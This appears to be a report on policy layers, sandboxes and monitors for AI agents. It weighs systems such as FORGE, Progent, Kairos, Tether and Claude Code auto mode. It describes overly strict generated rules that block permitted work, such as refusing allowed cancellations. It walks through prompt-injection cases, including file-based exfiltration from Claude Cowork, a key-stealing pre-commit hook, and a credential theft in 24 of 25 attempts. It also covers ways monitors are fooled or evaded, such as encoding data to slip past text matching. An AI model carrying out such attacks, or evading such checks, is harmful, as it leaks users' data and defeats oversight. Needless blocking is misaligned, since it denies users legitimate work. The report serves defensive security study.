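If a language model can write the policy, each site may need much less labour. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules from a description of each agent and a few sample rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs in cases it had not seen. For a household robot, its rules caught only 70.96% of dangerous actions, and 95.56% of the actions they stopped were dangerous. The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases caught, which is hard to reconcile with the 70.96% figure. In a driving simulator, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

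The mistakes o1 made resemble those of human authors. When asked to protect important configuration files, it sometimes wrote rules that covered only the files in its examples. It also banned all pouring when asked to prevent harmful spills, so the robot could not water a plant. Newer models may well do better.

Palumbo and colleagues checked more thoroughly for omissions. Their system splits a written policy into numbered requirements and checks that every requirement has a rule and vice versa. A model then describes each rule in plain language without seeing the original text, and the system compares the description with that text. Finally, the system revises the rules until their decisions all match those of a judge model on a set of recorded conversations.

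They produced ten translations of the airline policy this way and tested each on 15 new conversations. All ten had passed the final check, but only three did as well as the hand-written policy, which succeeded in all 15 conversations. In the five translations they analysed in detail, seven of the eight failures came from refusing cancellations that the airline allows. The rules demanded an approved reason for every cancellation, but the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The recorded conversations contained three attempted cancellations, all improper, so a rule that banned every cancellation would also have passed. Policies learned from a program's recorded behaviour have the same weakness.

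Progent instead uses a model to write a new policy for each task. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the policy might allow reading emails and nothing else. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and a logical solver checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not. Progent applies a stricter policy automatically but needs approval for a looser one, so an injected instruction can't give the agent new permissions without that approval.

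This check is exact, but it compares the new policy only with the old one, and the first policy might already permit too much. The check also contributed little to the main results, because Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every request. Successful attacks fell to 1.0% because the model, GPT-4o, proposed sensible policies. Its first policy alone had reduced them to 2.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, and calls that work error-prone, though it seems to describe an earlier version of Progent. Having a model write the policies reduces the labour, but somebody still has to find what the model missed. Palumbo and colleagues can check a policy against a written document, but none of these methods checks it against everything the tools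 can do.

### When the tools change

Many agents get their tools from separate servers, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server sends the agent's software a list of tools and their descriptions, and it can change the list later. The company that runs the server may never have seen the policy. The table shows what would happen in the earlier example, depending on how the layer treats a tool that no rule mentions.

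| Change on the server | Layer blocks unlisted tools | Layer allows unlisted tools |
|---|---|---|
| Adds share_file | The agent can't use it until someone writes a rule | The agent can send confidential files with it |
| Renames send_email | All email stops | The rule about email never applies again |
| Adds a "blind copy" argument to send_email | A rule that checks only the "to" field lets copies go outside | The same |
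| Makes read_file search other repositories too | A rule based on the repository's name misses confidential files | The same |

Blocking unlisted tools, as Progent does, turns the first two changes into visible failures. It doesn't help with the others, because the tool's name still matches. The repair can also go wrong if the server renames read_file and an administrator hastily allows the new name without marking it as a way to read confidential files. The policy would then not record when the agent reads one.

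Some of these failures would be silent. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about a tool's arguments or results can produce a rule that never matches and never reports an error. Reddy and colleagues let a call through whenever a gate crashes, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. If an airline renamed a database field that a gate reads, the gate might crash on every call and block nothing, although the software would log the errors.

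In one way, an agent is more exposed to such changes than a Java program. When Java 7 added new methods for reading files, an existing application didn't call them until a programmer changed its code or one of its libraries. An agent reads its tools' descriptions as it runs, so it may use a new tool the day it is added.

The frameworks around the model also change. AgentSpec applies its rules by intercepting a function in version 0.3.13 of LangChain, a popular agent framework. A release that reorganised that function could stop the rules from running.

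A site can reduce the risk by saving a copy of every tool's description and refusing to run if one changes. This would catch the first three changes in the table, but it would miss the fourth if the server's owner altered the tool without updating its description. It is unclear how much maintenance all this would require. The benchmarks behind the results above use fixed sets of tools, so they don't measure how often real tools change.

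### After a refusal

The best reason to expect a different outcome for agents is that they can often recover from a refusal. Elasticsearch's login library treated a refusal as an ordinary connection failure, but an agent can read the reason for a refusal and try something else.

This often worked in customer service. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. In the shop trials, it completed the task in 108 of the 131 with a blocked call. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a group of agents that research drug side effects and must get approval before querying a US government database. FORGE blocked 40 queries, and each time the agent obtained approval and tried again. The agents reached the right answer in all 15 trials, taking about 13% longer on average.

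Agents recovered from refusals much less often on AgentDojo. Under the policy that checks where each argument came from, they completed 36 of the 151 ordinary runs that included a refusal. Under the stricter policy, they completed only 10 of 287. This is probably because a refused airline agent had usually made a mistake and could still follow the rules, whereas on AgentDojo the policy often wrongly blocked something the task required, which is harder to replan around. Some agents don't recover even from their own mistakes. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five trials.

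Replanning also makes gaps in a policy more dangerous. A Java program that fails to open a file doesn't usually try other library methods, but an agent may try other tools. Progent's standard refusal message includes the instruction "Please try other tools or arguments". If the policy blocks send_email but overlooks the shell, an agent that follows this instruction may find the gap without an attacker's help.

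### Tasks that nobody has spelled out

A mail client does roughly the same things every day, so its policy can stay the same, but an agent may summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. Shi and colleagues point out that sending an email is legitimate if the user asked the agent to update a colleague, but may be a data leak if the user asked only for a summary. A policy loose enough to allow every task would stop few attacks, and one written for a single task would block most other tasks.

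Users also leave much of the task unstated. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. Nobody can write a tight policy for this in advance, because the email determines which tools the agent needs. Progent lets a model extend the policy after reading the email, but an email could also contain an attacker's instructions, so a person may have to decide which extensions are legitimate. FORGE avoids this risk by requiring a fixed policy before the agent starts, but it can't adapt to a task the policy's author didn't foresee.

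A fixed policy can also fail to enforce conditions that the user stated. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a highly rated hotel in Paris below a certain price, and an injected instruction told the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. FORGE's more permissive policy allowed the booking in three runs because the user had asked for a hotel and this one was on a trusted list, and no rule compared prices or ratings. The policy's author could add such a rule for hotels, but would then need others for flights, restaurants and anything else users ask an agent to choose.

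Some requirements concern the meaning of a message, which a rule about tool names and arguments can't easily express. Palumbo and colleagues wanted a personal assistant to tell a manager when its owner was busy without revealing why. Their rule uses a language model to check whether the reply gives a reason, such as a medical appointment. In their example, the check found a reason and the assistant had to rewrite the message. They acknowledge that the model will sometimes miss a cleverly worded reason, and they don't know how often this would happen under attack.

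## Will sandboxes and unclear ownership hold back agent policy layers too?

Sandboxes probably won't make agent policy layers unnecessary, because a sandbox that allows access to a service allows harmful uses of it as well as harmless ones. A stronger competitor to a company's own policy is the agent's built-in approval system. Ownership is still divided, though agent vendors now do much of the work that nobody took on for Polymer.

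### What comes with a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run code, often on a developer's own machine. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users were tiring of these prompts within weeks.

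Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the next step, an operating-system sandbox for shell commands. The commands and any programs they start can change files only in the working directory and reach only approved internet domains. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that the agent's file tools and local tool servers still run outside this sandbox, unless the user puts the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's Codex has a similar sandbox, along with a mode that runs without one.

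Both companies have since let a language model answer the prompts in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of its version in March and general availability in July. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip the review. For most other actions, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about any action it was inclined to block. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results, so instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent reviews requests to go outside the sandbox.

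Companies that want to write explicit rules can use a separate policy engine. Amazon's agent platform can check tool calls against rules written in Cedar, a language for access control. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) points out that Cedar checks each call separately. In August 2026 Amazon announced Dogwood, an extension that adds rules about earlier calls, and in October it announced Strands Box, a sandbox that uses Dogwood. NVIDIA's OpenShell combines limits on files with rules about network destinations. There seem to be no public figures on how many companies have written policies for any of these engines.

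### How often users approve

Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier data and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. High approval rates alone don't prove this, because most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

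An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

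The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that a user who carefully checks every action might lose some safety by switching to auto mode.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A user who had to approve every action outside the sandbox would have been interrupted 720 times.

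These figures suggest that a sandbox helps a policy layer more than it competes with it, because it lets routine work through and leaves the policy layer far fewer actions to judge. A classifier competes more directly because it judges those remaining actions without the customer having to write rules, but its decisions are less predictable than a written policy's. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

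### Two emails through one permitted service

Suppose that an agent may use its company's email service and makes two calls:

```
send_email(to="ana@ourcompany.example", attach="forecast.pdf")
send_email(to="sam@elsewhere.example",  attach="forecast.pdf")
```

Ana is a colleague and Sam is an outsider. A process sandbox can't identify an email's recipients, so it must allow both calls or block both. If a remote tool server sends the mail, the sandbox detects only connections to that server. A policy layer can read the recipient's address and block the second call, but someone still has to specify whether Sam is a customer expecting the forecast.

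An attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, exploited the same weakness. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most of the internet but allows Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could give the user a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Once the file was in the user's folder, the agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the files went to an approved address.

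Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that reads each request to its servers and passes only those carrying the session's own credentials. It now advises treating approval of a domain as permission to use every function the domain offers. Website operators had the same difficulty with the domains they approved under Content Security Policy. Anthropic could write a precise rule for its own service, but a company whose agent uses twenty outside services would need to understand what each one allows.

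In 2026, agents also reached real systems from tests that were supposed to isolate them, so the outer boundary needs defences behind it too.

### Tool calls and the scripts behind them

Adding a policy layer takes much less work than installing Polymer did. Most agent software already passes every tool call through a single piece of code, the dispatcher, so a developer can put the policy check there without a rewriter or modified libraries.

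This works well for a tool like send_email, but a script that the agent writes and runs can open files and network connections without going through the dispatcher again. FORGE has the same gap. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) add in *KAIROS* that a company can't put its own check inside a closed-source agent, and that any guarantee must be confirmed again after each update to the agent.

The research systems Kairos and Tether instead check a program's effects on files and the network, whether a tool call or a script causes them. Unlike an ordinary sandbox, they can delay an effect while they gather evidence about it.

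### Kairos: waiting before deciding

Hempel and colleagues' main example is a setup guide that tells an agent to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many projects use such hooks, but this one steals a private key. A monitor that has to decide as soon as the agent writes the file must either block a normal step or allow the malicious hook.

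Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. Here it defers the write by keeping the new file in a temporary layer that only the agent sees. The agent carries on and records a new version, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send the key to the attacker, but Kairos refuses the transmission under its policy and discards the hook. Kairos can also defer a network request that changes something by giving the agent a stand-in reply. But when the agent is fetching information, it needs the real answer, so Kairos must decide immediately.

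The policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos refuses any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control the effect, such as an email's recipient, match values from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. Everything else goes to an "oracle", which can be a person or a language model and cannot overturn the policy's refusals. For example, Kairos could release an email to an address the user typed, but would send one to an address the agent found on a web page to the oracle for a decision.

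Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of simulated tasks, using GPT-4.1 as the oracle. They measured the figures without a defence themselves for AgentDojo and took those for the other two benchmarks from the benchmarks' publishers.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
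| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo (attacker adapts to the defence) | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

When Hempel and colleagues refused every deferred effect instead of asking the oracle, a language model, the agent completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and the rate of successful attacks hardly changed. The written policy therefore provided most of the security, and the oracle made the system usable. The oracle was also a weak point. The adaptive attacks that succeeded involved tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

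Under attack on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of the user's tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without it, largely because later steps depended on effects that Kairos was still deferring.

The benchmarks don't test the system boundary, which is Kairos's main selling point. Their tools are simulations that never touch a real file or network, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for Kairos. The policy could therefore refer to each tool by name and to the specific argument that held the destination. In a real deployment, Kairos would receive only file operations and web requests, and would have to find the recipient inside a request. Hempel and colleagues did measure the real boundary's speed. It added about 1.9 ms to a file operation and 1.2 ms to a request.

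Kairos also recognises values by matching text. If an agent encodes a password before sending it, the match fails and the policy may let the password through. Hempel and colleagues' claims about which effects Kairos will authorise do not cover agents that deliberately disguise data.

### Tether: following data through shell commands

Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, addresses the problem that a shell command's text doesn't reveal everything the command will do. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

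For each command, Tether

1. runs it on a disposable layer over the file system, so that its changes don't yet affect the real files;
2. records its system calls and holds its outgoing network requests at a proxy;
3. translates what it observes into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload";
4. checks these actions against the policy, then either applies the changes and forwards the requests or discards them.

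Files carry labels such as "public" or "secret", and a copy inherits the original's label, so the policy can follow data through any number of temporary files. But Tether can't track data inside a program, so it treats anything a program writes as possibly containing anything the program has read. SASI's file-and-network policy treated a whole program similarly.

Tether's policy language is built on Lean 4, a system for checking mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used it to prove seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine or network. The proofs apply to actions that Tether has already translated from system calls, so they don't show that the translation is always correct. An attacking agent succeeded in 40% of trials against an early version, partly because of gaps in the tracing. After two rounds of fixes, its success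 rate fell to zero.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents to compare Tether with Claude Code's auto mode. They tested auto mode with its standard rules and also with their own policy added as text.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, standard rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
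| Auto mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions whose actions Tether can model. It leaves out sessions with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not yet follow. Sistla and colleagues also judged that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other needed a check by someone or something that understood their content. For example, no rule about data flows would stop an agent from adding malicious code to a file it was allowed to edit.

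A language model proposed the policy's rules, and Sistla and colleagues repeatedly tested them on traces from the same benchmarks and revised them, so the perfect score may not carry over to new attacks. They also had to label files and list permitted hosts for each task. Most false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, such as changes to the system's list of accounts during a software installation. Others came from a broad file search that happened to open a secret file. Tether's prototype also slows commands considerably and can't yet inspect most encrypted web traffic.

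### Who can set and override the rules

Claude Code and Codex divide control among the same four parties.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | Writes the classifier's fixed instructions and more than twenty default rules for blocking | Builds the sandbox and the reviewing agent |
| Employer | Can set a default mode, turn auto mode off and add rules that auto mode must always enforce | Can limit which sandbox modes staff may use and which network destinations the agent may reach |
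| User | Can allow particular commands, name trusted services and switch modes | Can allow particular commands and choose whether a person or the reviewing agent handles requests |
| Tool provider | Can change what a remote tool does after someone has approved it | Can supply labels that help determine whether a tool call needs approval |

The employer's control isn't always final. In Claude Code, a user can get around a rule that auto mode always enforces by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. Codex lets an employer prohibit the mode that runs without a sandbox, and OpenAI describes doing this internally. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also lists the tool provider's labels among the triggers for a review, so if Codex relied on a label that wrongly described a tool as harmless, the call might never reach the reviewer.

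A code repository can also contain settings for the agent, which gives the repository's author some influence over it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In one, a repository's settings file could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands at startup. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading such settings, and it doesn't let a project's settings file turn on auto mode.

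There seems to be no independent survey of who maintains these rules in practice. Anthropic's usage data suggest that many individual users write them badly. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so about half or nearly all rule writers could have had such a broad rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with "python".

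This resembles the Security Manager, whose users often granted their code every permission. Vendors have responded by taking over more of the policy. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest permissions while it is on, and comes with default rules that a customer can use unchanged. Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, but left it optional for enterprise customers while their administrators reviewed the change. One customer, Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 employees and, according to Anthropic, no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. One customer's experience, reported by the vendor, is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows a company choosing the vendor's policy over its own.

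An employer still has reason to set some rules that its staff can't change. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that checks actions against what the user wanted had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have worked.

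In a company, Kairos would need a similar separation of roles. Hempel and colleagues assume that whoever writes the policy also gives the agent its task, which suits a developer working alone. An employer that wanted protection against its staff's mistakes would have to write the policy itself and decide which of the staff's instructions to trust.
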